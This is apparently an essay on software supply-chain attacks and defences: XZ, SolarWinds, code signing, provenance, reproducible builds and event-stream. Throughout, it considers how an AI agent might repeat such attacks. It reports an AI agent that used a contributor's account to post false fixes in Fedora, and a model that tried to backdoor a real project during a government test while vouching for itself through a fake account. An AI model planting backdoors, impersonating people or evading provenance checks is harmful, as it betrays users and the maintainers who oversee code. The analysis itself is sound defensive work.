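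The most direct evidence is one person's account of an honest project. In *How I Used Agentic Engineering to Become a Top 5% Contributor*, a developer writing as dparkmit reports that he worked with AI agents and that maintainers of Dify, a platform for building AI applications, accepted 19 of his pull requests in 25 days. By comparison, Collin had accepted four of Jia Tan's patches by late April 2022, after almost six months. The two projects are very different, though, and having 19 changes accepted falls far short of having the right to publish releases. The agents made the developer's work faster but did not give reviewers more time, and he had also spent a week sending changes to another project where nobody reviewed them.

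Two other cases are less informative about the effort required. At Fedora, an AI agent closed bug reports, posted false fixes and got bad code into the system's installer, according to It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc*. It acted through the account of an established contributor, who said someone had stolen his credentials. If so, the agent was using trust that a person had earned. In the UK government test, Claude Mythos 5 spent 34 hours trying to get a backdoor into a real project and used a fake account to vouch for itself, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). One model can evidently play both the contributor and the supporters, but a 34-hour attempt is little evidence of whether it could keep that up for fourteen months.

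So AI very likely reduces the labour, but there is little evidence that it shortens the wait. How soon a maintainer hands over control depends on how tired they are, how much they need help and how long they want to know someone first. An agent may lose little by waiting, as with the browser extensions that stayed harmless for years, and maintainers may give a long record less weight once it takes little effort to build.

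Przymus and Durieux suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that no individual builds a reputation from them. That would help with contributors who admit to using a tool. But "Jia Tan" was probably a false name, and an agent could also pose as a person to get the credit.

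## SolarWinds, and what a code signature proves

Jia Tan had the right to sign releases of XZ Utils, so the malicious archives carried genuine signatures. A backdoor can get a genuine signature even when everyone working on the product is honest. In 2020, the software company SolarWinds unknowingly signed a backdoor and sent it to thousands of customers.

### A signed update with someone else's code in it

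SolarWinds makes Orion, software that administrators use to monitor the machines on a large network. Much of the US federal government used it. Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into SolarWinds' network as early as January 2019, according to *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by GAO, the office that audits the government for Congress.

In January 2021, SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. Four months later, in *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the company moved that date back to about January 2019. It still did not know how the intruders had got in.

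In October 2019, the intruders tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. They put the real backdoor, which investigators later named SUNBURST, into releases between March and June 2020. They altered the product during the build and never touched the source code repository, so developers who reread their own source would have seen nothing wrong. SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it out through its normal update process (Krebs on Security, 2021). *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims*, the first technical account, published by the security company FireEye, dates the signature on one altered component to March 24, 2020. In June the intruders removed their code from SolarWinds' systems, but customers kept the versions they had already installed.

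Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them through the backdoor. News reports often gave the larger figure as the number of victims. Some customers never installed the download. Others installed it on a server with no internet access, where the backdoor could not reach its operators. Among the rest, only a very small proportion seem to have had any contact with the intruders' server. SolarWinds has an interest in a low figure, but Mandia (2021), in *Prepared Statement of Kevin Mandia, CEO of FireEye, Inc*, also told Congress that the number of breached organisations was in the dozens, with thousands more left vulnerable.

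On those figures, well under one percent of downloads led to a break-in. The intruders left most of their footholds unused, which probably helped them stay hidden. Mandia says they went after specific information and specific people, with no "fishing expeditions".

### How FireEye found it

One of the organisations they chose was FireEye, which investigates computer break-ins. In late November 2020, an alert showed that someone had registered a second phone to receive login codes for an employee's account. People often do this when they buy a new phone, but FireEye investigated and found that the employee had not registered it. The intruders had by then been in FireEye's network for several months, according to Dark Reading's *SolarWinds Attackers Lurked for 'Several Months' in FireEye's Network*.

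More than 100 FireEye employees worked on the case over the following weeks. They decided to take the Orion software apart after running out of nearly every other lead on how the intruders got in. Bloomberg Law's *FireEye Discovered SolarWinds Breach While Probing Own Hack* (2020) quotes a FireEye executive as saying they went through 50,000 lines of code. FireEye notified SolarWinds on December 12 and published its findings the next day, about nine months after the first malicious release.

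FireEye's discovery depended less on luck than Andres Freund's discovery of the XZ backdoor, since FireEye had the staff and the habit of investigating odd alerts. But it still began with a clue unrelated to Orion. According to Mandia, the other victims did not know anything was wrong until the police or a company such as FireEye or Microsoft told them.

FireEye also found a kill switch in SUNBURST and activated it with help from Microsoft and the domain company GoDaddy. That disabled the backdoor without anyone having to visit each machine, but it did not remove the intruders from networks where they had already set up other ways in. SolarWinds now builds its software in three separate environments and compares the results, so an intruder would have to alter all three in the same way to avoid detection.

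In late March 2023, 3CX, which makes software for business phone calls, disclosed that its Windows and Mac applications contained code that let attackers run programs on customers' machines. Krebs on Security (2023) reports that the attack began in 2022, when a 3CX employee installed a tampered copy of X_TRADER, a financial trading program. Two days after infecting the employee's personal computer, the intruders used the employee's credentials to enter the company's network, and they eventually reached the machines that built both applications. Investigators attributed the attack to Lazarus, a North Korean state group. 3CX had more than 600,000 customers, though MITRE's *3CX Supply Chain Attack* notes that the attack affected only some of their systems. According to Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack*, the maker of X_TRADER objected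 to the term "supply-chain attack" because it had never supplied 3CX and had already withdrawn the program. The objection is fair, but it also means that the intruders reached a product with 12 million users because one employee installed a discontinued program from a company that wasn't a 3CX supplier.

### How code signing works

Orion's signature was valid throughout, and the steps of signing show why.

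1. The publisher's computer runs the finished file through a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number called a hash. Changing one letter of the file gives a completely different hash, and with modern functions nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one.
2. The publisher has a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. Its computer combines the private key with the hash to produce the signature.
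3. The publisher sends out the file with the signature and a certificate. The certificate links the public key to the name of a person or company. A certificate authority, an organisation whose job is to check such names, has signed it.
4. The user's computer calculates the hash of the file it received, and uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.
5. The computer also checks that the certificate comes from an authority it already trusts and that the authority has not revoked it.

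RSA, one widely used method, does this with remainders. The public key contains an exponent e and a number n, which is the product of two secret prime numbers. The private key is another exponent, d. For a hash h, the signature is s = h^d mod n, where "mod n" means the remainder after dividing by n. The user's computer calculates s^e mod n and checks that the result is h.

With toy values of n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, a file whose hash is 4 gets the signature 16, because 4^7 is 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. Anyone can check this with the public key, since 16^3 is 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the signature no longer matches. Making a new signature requires d, which anyone who can factor 33 into 3 and 11 can work out. Real systems use an n with hundreds of digits, which is far harder to factor, and add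 padding to the hash before signing it.

A valid signature therefore shows that a file was signed with a particular key and has not changed since. It does not show that the code is safe, that the signer is honest, or that the signer knew what was in the file. SolarWinds' customers received exactly the file that SolarWinds had signed, but the intruders had made their change before step 1.

Signing probably still made the intruders' work harder. Someone who only swapped the file on SolarWinds' download server could not have signed the replacement. The intruders had to reach the build process, and they spent more than a year inside the company's network before the first malicious release.

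An attacker can also get around a signature by breaking its cryptography, and AI has made progress on this against older keys. In September 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to factor an 896-bit RSA number and warned that many organisations could now break 1024-bit keys, PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. In November, Google DeepMind's agents, working with human experts, found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, one of which bypasses older protections on signatures, according to Digg's *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*. New code-signing certificates have needed RSA keys of at least 3072 bits since 2021. On December 5, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. It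 doesn't name the algorithms, so it is unclear whether code signing is at risk, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. A forger could use a weakness in code signing to sign software as SolarWinds, but a publisher wouldn't need one to sign its own software with its own key.

### Checks on where a release came from

Since SolarWinds, developers have added checks on the process that produces a file. Three of these checks, which work together, are now common on package registries.

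Sigstore is a free signing service that spares developers from guarding a private key for years. A person or an automated build authenticates through an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate that lasts about ten minutes. It also records the signature in a public log, where a project's owners can look for signatures they did not make.

The SLSA framework defines levels of provenance, the signed record of a file's source and build system. At Build level 2, a hosted build service produces the record, so a simple impostor cannot get one that names the real project's repository. Level 3 also isolates builds, so that one build cannot interfere with another or reach the keys that sign the record. The provenance built into npm meets level 2.

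Trusted publishing, which npm has offered since July 2025, replaces the long-lived tokens that maintainers used for uploading packages. Such a token works like a password, so anyone who steals it can publish. With trusted publishing, a maintainer tells npm which repository and which workflow (an automated release script) may publish a package. Datadog Security Labs' *Decoding the recommendations for npm maintainers* describes this setting as a policy on "who is allowed to publish what and from where". When the workflow runs, GitHub, which hosts the repository and owns npm, gives it a signed identity token. npm exchanges this token for a publishing permission that expires within minutes.

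These checks make stolen passwords less useful, but attackers have found ways into the release process itself. On May 11, 2026, attackers ran their code inside the release workflow of TanStack, a family of tools for building websites, and published malicious versions of 42 packages, which then spread to other projects. The packages' provenance was valid and named the correct repository and workflow. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), SLSA's own analysis, acknowledges that this valid provenance protected nobody: "the evidence is accurate, but the build was not what the producer intended".

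The SLSA project argues that TanStack's build did not meet level 3, and that level 3 would have blocked this particular route. The project has a reason to defend its framework, but the argument is specific and looks right. The project also concedes that level 3 cannot show whether the source code was written with good intentions. The workflow runs that published the packages had ended in failure, so a simpler check that needs no new cryptography, an alert for packages published by failed runs, might have caught the attack within minutes.

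There were other cases like TanStack. On June 1, attackers used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 malicious packages under a Red Hat name. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* found that every trust control had passed. In September, Mascellino's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance.

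### An abandoned name and a stolen credential

In October 2026, the security company Bloom Security disclosed a flaw in trusted publishing. npm had been identifying a project's repository by name, so if a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could sometimes register the old name and gain the right to publish the package. GitHub also gives every repository a permanent number, but npm did not check it until the repository had published the package at least once. A Bloom researcher quoted in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) compared this to a house key passing to the next occupant after the owner leaves.

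Bloom counted more than 1,500 exposed packages, which together had over a million downloads a month, or only several hundred each on average (Zorz, 2026, *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*). Bloom demonstrated the flaw on its own packages. The releases it published this way carried valid provenance, which correctly named a repository that the wrong people owned. Nobody knows whether a real attacker used the flaw.

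Bloom had reported it on June 6, and GitHub confirmed it three days later but did not announce the fix until October 2. A newly created trusted-publishing setting now expires unless the project uses it within 48 hours, and the first use ties it to the permanent number. The delay is a little surprising because GitHub (2026) had announced in April that it was adding permanent numbers to the tokens its workflows send to cloud services, to stop new owners of recycled names from getting in.

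This flaw was in how npm identified a publisher, and better identification fixed it. An attack like the one on Ethersphere a month later is harder to prevent that way. Ethersphere makes tools for Swarm, a network that stores files across many people's computers. On November 9, an attacker used stolen credentials for the project's automated build system to publish malicious versions of two of its tools, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026). The code could steal the keys to a user's cryptocurrency wallet and install a backdoor.

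The malicious version of one tool, bee-js, was the newest on npm for about 75 minutes. The malicious version of the other, Swarm Desktop, stayed on GitHub for about eight and a half hours, and the app's built-in updater could offer it to Windows computers and newer Macs within ten minutes. Few people seem to have received either. A security company estimated about 10 downloads of bee-js, and the count for Swarm Desktop reached 65. Both figures include researchers and automated scanners. Nobody had reported stolen funds that day.

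The malicious releases came from the project's own system, so a check of their origin would have correctly confirmed it without detecting the attack. The maintainers released a clean version the same day, signed with a new certificate, presumably because they could no longer trust the old one. The updater that could deliver the malicious version also delivered the clean one, although Linux users had to replace the malicious version by hand. Installing the clean version did not remove any backdoor that the malicious one had already installed.

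npm has also begun to check what a package contains before releasing it. Projects can hold a new version in a staging area until a maintainer approves it, and since September 2026 a maintainer can approve it only after npm has finished scanning it for malware, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). The approval might have helped Ethersphere, since the stolen credentials belonged to an automated system and not to a maintainer. The scan is the part that would matter if the maintainer were the attacker.

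### If an AI signed its own software

To repeat the SolarWinds attack, an AI would first have to break into a supplier. If it reached the build process, the code signature would protect customers no better than it did against Russian intelligence.

An AI that offers its own software does not need to break into a vendor's systems. The software's signature and provenance would be accurate, but users could not learn from them what the program was for.

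Signatures would still catch an AI that pretended to be someone else, provided somebody checked them. The AI could not produce Postmark's signature for a fake Postmark tool, and if it altered another publisher's file after release, the existing signature would no longer match. SLSA warns that users also need to compare a package's provenance with the source they expected, because valid provenance alone is not enough. Bloom estimates that AI agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, and if the agents do not make this comparison, probably nobody does.

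Source code provenance goes a little further, because the newest version of SLSA can record whether somebody reviewed a change and which accounts took part. That would make it harder for one intruder to slip code into an honest project with several maintainers. But in a project that an AI runs alone, the AI could operate the reviewer's account too, much as Claude Mythos 5 used a fake account in the UK government test.

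Signing is risky for a dishonest publisher. Once investigators identify one malicious program, they can look for others signed with the same key or published from the same account, much as Koi Security connected ShadyPanda's extensions through shared servers. A certificate authority can also revoke the certificate. Apple can do this for Mac software, and Macs then generally refuse to open programs signed with it. That comes closer to remote removal than anything the authorities had for the 911 S5 VPN programs. But revocation happens only after someone finds the problem, and a publisher who can easily get another certificate or account can start again.

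### Would it help to know who the publisher is?

The best argument for checking publishers' identities is that it makes it harder for a banned publisher to start again. Certificate authorities already check names for commercial code signing, but anyone can open an account on npm. If registries required proof of a legal identity, an AI could not easily create a hundred accounts, and it would lose a verified identity with each ban. The requirement would also have hindered the people behind ShadyPanda, who had well over a hundred extensions by Koi's count.

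It might also have stopped Jia Tan, whose name was probably false. Whoever ran the account would have needed forged documents or a real person willing to take the blame. A government could arrange either without much trouble, so this would mostly deter criminals and, perhaps, AI agents acting on their own.

However, an identity check only establishes who holds an account, not who is using it. The developer who used AI agents for his contributions to Dify would have passed any such check, and so would the Fedora contributor whose account an agent used, apparently without his knowledge. An AI might also find someone to open an account for it, for money or because they believed in the project.

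Attackers also target people whose identities are verified, because a trusted name makes an account more valuable to steal. Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter by a maintainer of widely used JavaScript software, describes a campaign against well-known maintainers who work under their real names. The attackers posed as ordinary business contacts and pressed the maintainers to install "review software".

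Identifiable publishers also sometimes cause the harm themselves. In June 2026, at least seven npm packages appeared with names that imitated products from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. They quietly collected details of developers' accounts and were downloaded about 20,000 times. OpenSourceMalware's *Cybersecurity Startup Publishes Infostealers to NPM* traced them to a security start-up. Prosecutors were also able to name and charge YunHe Wang, but only after his alleged scheme had run for years.

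Identity checks would burden honest volunteers most, and some of them have good reasons not to give their legal names. The checks are probably not worth that burden for a photo sorter with fifty users. They make more sense for packages that millions of computers install automatically, especially if account holders are held responsible for whatever an agent publishes under their names. Signing code doesn't require anyone to review it, but this responsibility would give account holders a reason to do so before release.

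## Reproducible builds

SolarWinds signed a program that did not match its source code, and customers had no way to tell. They would have needed a second copy, built elsewhere from the same source, to compare with the one they received. That comparison works only if untampered builds produce the same file every time. The Reproducible Builds project's *Definitions* defines a build as reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the finished files bit for bit.

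### Two builds and two hashes

Suppose the programmer with the photo sorter releases a new version. A build server compiles her source, puts the program online and records which compiler and dependencies it used. A volunteer with no connection to the server downloads the same source, sets up the same tools and builds the program again. The server and the volunteer each calculate a hash of the program they built. The hashes here are invented and cut to four characters.

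| Situation | Build server's hash | Volunteer's hash |
|---|---|---|
| Honest build server | 7c1f | 7c1f |
| Compromised build server | e02a | 7c1f |

In the second row, an intruder on the server has added code during the build. The source has not changed, so the volunteer gets 7c1f as before, but the program on the download page now gives e02a. Its signature may still be valid. The mismatch alone doesn't show which machine is compromised, since the intruder could be on the volunteer's, but a third person's build would help identify it. Somebody then has to take the two files apart to learn what the extra code does.

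The two builders need to be independent. If the volunteer had copied a tampered tool from the server, both would have got e02a and seen nothing wrong. Kenichiro Muto and Kuniyasu Suzaki raise this objection in a paper summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026), and propose recording which files a build actually used.

### Why honest builds differ

Many programs fail the test even though nobody has tampered with them. Build tools often write the current time into the finished file, so two builds a minute apart differ. They may also pack files in whatever order the disk lists them. It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory* lists another cause, identifiers that tools generate afresh for each build, and GNU's *Reproducible Builds* mentions the names of the user and the build directory.

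Some causes are harder to guess. A test version of GNOME's clock application stopped being reproducible because its sound files got a new serial number with every build, according to the February 2026 report of Reproducible Builds. In another case, a rebuild of the search tool grep matched the original on one server but not on another, because the build downloaded translations from the internet that had changed in the meantime.

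Developers remove most of these differences by standardizing whatever varies between builds. Instead of the current time, build tools can use the date in a setting called SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, which is usually the date of the last change to the source. Sorting the files before packing them keeps their order the same. Builders can also agree on a directory name, language and time zone. One of the project's tools changes the order in which a disk lists its files, to expose programs that depend on that order. Another, diffoscope, shows where two files differ.

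Removing harmless differences between builds helps security because a backdoor is easier to miss among thousands of them. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to Debian developers in May 2026, Levsen said the differences came mostly from timestamps, then build paths, then "all the rest", and added that there might be backdoors somewhere in there.

### A compiler with a hidden change

Two builders can produce matching builds that are both wrong if they use the same compiler, the program that turns source code into processor instructions. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

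Many compilers are written in the language they compile, so building a new version takes an older one. Thompson made two alterations to a compiler. The first made it add a secret way in when it compiled Unix's login program. The second made it add both alterations when it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete them from the compiler's source. Anyone who read that source would find nothing wrong, but rebuilding it with the existing compiler would produce another altered copy.

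Thompson put the alteration into a working compiler, and David A. Wheeler later found a way to detect such changes, called diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005 and developed in a 2009 dissertation. Malka (2025), in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor*, therefore goes a little too far in calling Thompson's attack a thought experiment and "completely undetectable".

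The test uses the suspect compiler A, its source code s, and another compiler T with a different origin. It assumes that compiling s with A produces A, as A's makers claim.

1. Compile s with T, and call the result A1. Its bytes differ from A's because T translates code in its own way, but it should behave as s describes.
2. Compile s with A1, and call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A.

If A has no hidden change, then A and A1 are both compiled from s and behave the same way. They must produce the same output when they compile s, so A2 is identical to A. If A has a hidden change that is not in s, it adds that change to its output whenever it compiles s. A1 never had the change, so A2 lacks it and does not match A.

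T can be slow or old, and can even contain malicious code, as long as that code doesn't affect this test. Compiling must also be deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output. Otherwise, A2 could differ for a harmless reason. Wheeler formally proved that the method works under its assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, which builds much of Linux, and a small compiler with a malicious change like Thompson's.

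Bootstrappable builds avoid starting from an existing compiler. As Malka describes it, developers start with a program small enough to inspect by hand and use it to build a very simple assembler (a translator for the processor's own instructions). They use that assembler to build a better one, and continue until they have a modern C compiler. Developers of Guix, a Linux distribution, have reduced the starting program to 357 bytes.

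Laurent Huberdeau's master's thesis starts from the Unix command shell instead. His C compiler, pnut, can build itself from readable source with any standard shell. Different people wrote the various shells, so the shells can also provide the independence that Wheeler's test needs. All these methods still require trusting the processor, and usually the operating system too.

### How far adoption has come

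Debian's release team made the largest recent change. In *bits from the release team*, Gevers (2026) announced on May 10, 2026 that Debian "must ship reproducible packages". On May 9, Debian's software had begun keeping new packages out of the testing edition if a rebuilding service could not reproduce them. It also blocks updates that would make a reproducible package no longer reproducible.

Levsen explained that older packages that have never built reproducibly can stay for now, and Gevers (2026), in *Re: bits from the release team*, invited maintainers to request exceptions. It's FOSS therefore slightly overstates the requirement when it calls reproducible builds mandatory.

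Levsen reported that 97.2% of packages in Debian's testing edition reproduced on ordinary PC processors, and 512 source packages had failures. The share that reproduced was 95.6% for the stable release, Debian 13, but only 82.7% for its security updates. The security updates are a small group, with 15 failing sources, but people are told to install them quickly.

All these percentages come from rebuilding the files that users download. An older Debian test builds each package twice under deliberately different conditions, and Reproducible Builds lists 95.4% for the same edition. That test is good at finding carelessly written build scripts, but it doesn't check the official file, so it could not reveal a compromised build server. The May 2026 Reproducible Builds report makes the same distinction.

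Users can now act on the results with repro-threshold, a tool that developers demonstrated in June 2026. It lets Debian install a package only if enough independent servers have reproduced it. That rule may be too strict for many people, since 60 of 2,268 packages would have failed it on an example system in Levsen's talk. Debian also had only five or six rebuilding servers, and Levsen asked the audience to set up more rather than "put all your trust in me".

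NixOS, a distribution that stores an exact build recipe for every package, has similar results. *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025) found reproducibility rates between 69% and 91% for 2017 to 2023, and traced about 15% of the failures to embedded build dates. A later study by Julien Malka, Stefano Zacchiroli and Théo Zimmermann reports up to 93% in 2024. These rates are not directly comparable with Debian's, because the researchers rebuilt old versions years later.

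Package registries are much further behind. In July 2025, Google launched OSS Rebuild for packages from npm, PyPI and crates.io, Rust's registry. According to *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025), the service works out a likely build recipe, rebuilds the package and compares the result with the published one after removing differences such as how the files were compressed. If the two match, Google publishes signed provenance for the package, with no work required from the maintainer. So far, according to Google's *OSS Rebuild*, the service covers only the most popular packages in each registry.

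Jens Dietrich and three colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases on PyPI, and the July 2026 Reproducible Builds report summarises their results. Only 19.1% of OSS Rebuild's versions were byte-for-byte identical to the published files. The researchers' own tool, which ignores differences its rules class as harmless, accepted 78.9% of the rebuilds that used equivalent source. This looser check is much more useful in practice, but it requires trusting those rules.

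Docker images are reproducible even less often. Oreofe Solarin sampled 2,000 GitHub projects that had instructions for building a Docker image. Only 56% produced an image, and 2.7% of those images were reproducible. Changing the build settings raised that to about 21%.

Builds also become harder to check as time passes. F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps, tests whether each app is reproducible when it publishes it. Researchers later tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had passed this test, and 83% still built. Most of the others failed because a dependency had disappeared. Of the versions that built, 94% still matched the published app. An investigator who starts years after a release may therefore be unable to build a copy to compare with it.

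### Changes made during the build

The SolarWinds attack fits the second row of the table. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* describes reproducible builds as a counter to attacks on the build process. If SolarWinds's Orion software had been reproducible and someone had rebuilt each release on a clean machine, the hashes would have stopped matching at the first backdoored release, months before FireEye discovered the attack.

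Customers could not have done this themselves, because Orion's source was not public. SolarWinds would have had to do it or give an outside auditor the source. The company now runs a version of this check internally, using three separate builds, but customers have to take its word for the result.

Open-source projects can let anyone check that a published build matches its source. DevGuard, a security tool, builds its Docker images on both GitHub and a German government platform and compares the hashes. Its developers argue that this protects against tampering better than provenance alone. The TanStack attack supports their argument, because the malicious packages had valid provenance, but a clean rebuild from the source it named would probably not have matched them. To protect users, however, someone would have had to do that rebuild before they installed the packages, and OSS Rebuild checks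 packages after publication.

### Would it have exposed the XZ backdoor?

Whether a rebuild would have exposed the XZ backdoor depends on what the rebuild starts from, because part of the backdoor was only in the release archives. A rebuild from one of those archives would have given a matching hash. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) makes this point and shows how common the risk was. It examined about 61 Debian packages that popular server software relies on, and found that only 10 used the archive that a hosting site generates automatically from the repository. For 9 of them, it could not determine exactly where the code came from. Debian's 97.2% would not have helped, because its rebuilds start from the source archive that Debian has already accepted.

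Malka tried a more promising method, building XZ once from the archive and once from the repository and comparing the finished programs. NixOS developers often prefer GitHub's automatic archives, but they could not use one for XZ and had used Jia Tan's archive instead. NixOS needs XZ very early to unpack other packages' source code, and the tools that prepare the repository version for building also need XZ. Malka proposed building XZ again from the repository once those tools were available.

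When XZ's main library was built from the archive and from the repository, the two builds of a version without the backdoor were identical. This is encouraging because people soon ignore a check that keeps raising false alarms. The two builds of the backdoored version were also identical, because the backdoor was made for systems such as Debian and Fedora and did not install itself on NixOS. The builds differed only when Malka recreated the conditions the backdoor checked for. The library was then 258 KB when built from the archive and 210 KB when built from the repository.

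The check would have found nothing on NixOS as it was, and Malka admits that the article's title is "a little bit catchy", but NixOS's finished program contained no backdoor. The same comparison would probably have caught the backdoor on Debian or Fedora, where the finished program did contain it. XZ would have had to build reproducibly from both sources, and someone would have had to run the comparison routinely. The copy of XZ already in use would also have had to be unable to interfere with the second build, which is the problem Thompson described. Malka thinks such interference would be extremely complex to arrange.

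A Debian developer was more pessimistic in Optimized by Otto's *Could the XZ backdoor have been detected*. He concluded that a diligent packager who compared the archive with the repository could not reasonably have spotted the malicious part. In one later, legitimate release of XZ, the files found only in the archive included a generated script of more than 26,000 lines. His conclusion is compatible with Malka's, because Malka compares finished programs. Source differences that have no effect on the program don't appear in that comparison, and nobody has to read the script.

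An attacker who expected the comparison might have behaved differently. Vincent Bernat argued on a Debian mailing list that if Debian had built from the repository, the part of the backdoor missing from it would have been there too. The reply, *Re: Validating tarballs against git repositories* (2024), leaves open how much the change would have helped, but notes that more developers now build and test from the repository. Bernat is probably right that Jia Tan would have adapted, but the whole backdoor would then have been where people were most likely to look at it.

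Developers have started to close this gap. In *Verified Reproducible Tarballs*, Josefsson (2025) considers either no longer building from archives that differ from the repository or publishing the steps for deriving the archive so that others can repeat them. PostgreSQL, the database Freund works on, already makes its archives reproducible. In March 2026, Giraud reported the launch of debaudit, which according to Debian compares its source packages with the original projects' releases or repositories. The rebuilding service does not make this comparison.

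### If an AI wrote the program

An AI agent could publish its own photo sorter with an unwanted function in the source and still make the build perfectly reproducible. Every volunteer who rebuilt it would get the same hash, so the check would give no warning. Levsen acknowledges in the slides that insecure software remains insecure even when its build is reproducible. A matching hash also doesn't cover code that a program downloads later, as Clean Master did.

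If an AI shipped a program containing code that was missing from the public source, anyone who repeated the build would get a program that didn't match the shipped one. If the two matched, reviewers would at least know they were reading the code the program was built from, and that code would stay on record after the program had spread.

The AI could also keep the software's source closed, as many honest companies do, so that outsiders could not rebuild it. MaskVPN's users installed it without seeing any source. For packages on a registry, OSS Rebuild does not issue an attestation if the package contains code missing from its source repository, but many honest packages also lack attestations, so a missing one is very weak evidence of a problem. Google probably would not have tried to rebuild a new package from an unknown publisher, because it would not be popular enough.

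Suozzo reports that in early experiments, language models could work out how to build a project from its written instructions with limited human help, even for the most complex builds. If this works widely, Google or anyone else could rebuild far more of the small packages that nobody checks today, including those written by AI agents, though someone would still have to read the source code.

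## event-stream, dependency auditing and code review

In 2018, an attacker stole from users of Copay, a Bitcoin wallet app, by changing a small package that the app's developers had probably never looked at. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis and colleagues, 2022) points out that a modern application can have hundreds or thousands of dependencies, so its developers write only a small part of it.

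### A volunteer and a new dependency

event-stream is a JavaScript package that helps programs handle data arriving in pieces. In 2018 it had about two million downloads a week, and more than 1,500 other packages depended on it. Its creator, Dominic Tarr, had written over 450 packages. In August or early September, a stranger using the name right9ctrl offered to help maintain event-stream and add a feature that another user had suggested three years earlier. Tarr accepted and gave the stranger full publishing rights.

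The new maintainer, right9ctrl, made a few harmless changes, such as improving the examples, and on September 9 added a dependency called flatmap-stream, which supplied the promised feature. A new version of flatmap-stream released on October 5 contained malicious code. The attack took one or two months from right9ctrl's first offer of help, compared with the 28 months Jia Tan worked on XZ before publishing a malicious release.

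Many projects received the new version automatically, because developers often tell npm to accept any compatible update. The code did nothing in nearly all of them. According to npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), it worked only when Copay's developers were preparing a release of their app. It then became part of the app and looked for accounts with more than 100 Bitcoin, or 1,000 units of a related currency, to steal their keys. Copay first said that no affected version had reached the public, but later confirmed that several had.

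Snyk's *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018) reports 8 million downloads before the backdoor was discovered. This figure measures how far the code spread, but it can't be read as a count of people harmed, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. Arvanitis and colleagues say only that the attack directly affected "several users".

On October 29, a developer reported an unexpected warning from nodemon, a programming tool. The warning appeared because the malicious code used an outdated function, but for three weeks nobody recognised it as a sign of an attack. On November 20, a user named Ayrton Sparling reported the strange dependency. npm removed it on November 26, the day npm says its security team learned of the dependency.

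Detection therefore took 46 days. Snyk's *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream* gives two and a half months, which fits a count from September 9, when the dependency was added but was apparently still harmless. As with XZ, someone noticed the first sign while working on something else.

### What an audit would have reported on October 5

Dependency auditing means listing the outside code a program uses and checking it for known flaws or signs of malicious code. Suppose the programmer with the photo sorter had used event-stream and audited her dependencies on the day the malicious version appeared.

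A software bill of materials lists a program's components and their versions. An accurate one would have included flatmap-stream and its new version number, with nothing to suggest a problem. It would have become useful on November 26, when she needed to know whether her program was affected. *Rising From the Ashes* (Ciocarlie, Grosse and colleagues, 2026) warns that these lists can contain the wrong dependencies or versions, so even then the list might have been unreliable.

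A lockfile records the exact versions a project has installed, so that later installations use the same ones. If hers dated from before September 9, she would have kept the old event-stream and avoided the attack without knowing it. If she had created it on October 5, after the malicious release, it would have kept her on the malicious version without any warning. Arvanitis and colleagues think that locking versions could have delayed the attack but probably not stopped it, since Copay's developers could still have updated by hand. Locking versions also delays security fixes. Waiting periods for new releases, which some package managers now offer, involve the same trade-off.

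A vulnerability scanner compares a program's dependencies with a database of known flaws. On October 5 it would have reported nothing wrong with flatmap-stream, because nobody had found the flaw yet. Microsoft's *Blocking malicious versions of event-stream and flatmap-stream packages* dates npm's advisory to November 26, so for 52 days a clean scan showed only that the flaw wasn't in the database. After the advisory, npm's own scanner could identify affected projects, and Microsoft blocked the packages in its service for building software.

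Mozilla's cargo vet, released in 2022 for the programming language Rust, checks whether a person the project trusts has read each version of each dependency. Projects can share their audits, and a reviewer who knows an earlier version needs to read only the changes. Any version without an audit fails the check unless the project has made an exception for it.

cargo vet did not exist in 2018 and does not cover JavaScript, but an equivalent for npm would have reported on October 5 that nobody trusted had read the new flatmap-stream. It would have given the same message for a harmless release, so a busy programmer might have made an exception. If she had opened the package instead, she would have had a good chance of noticing something. Arvanitis and colleagues say its function was very hard to work out, but that it contained references to cryptography which would have looked suspicious in a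 package like this. She didn't need to understand the code to refuse it.

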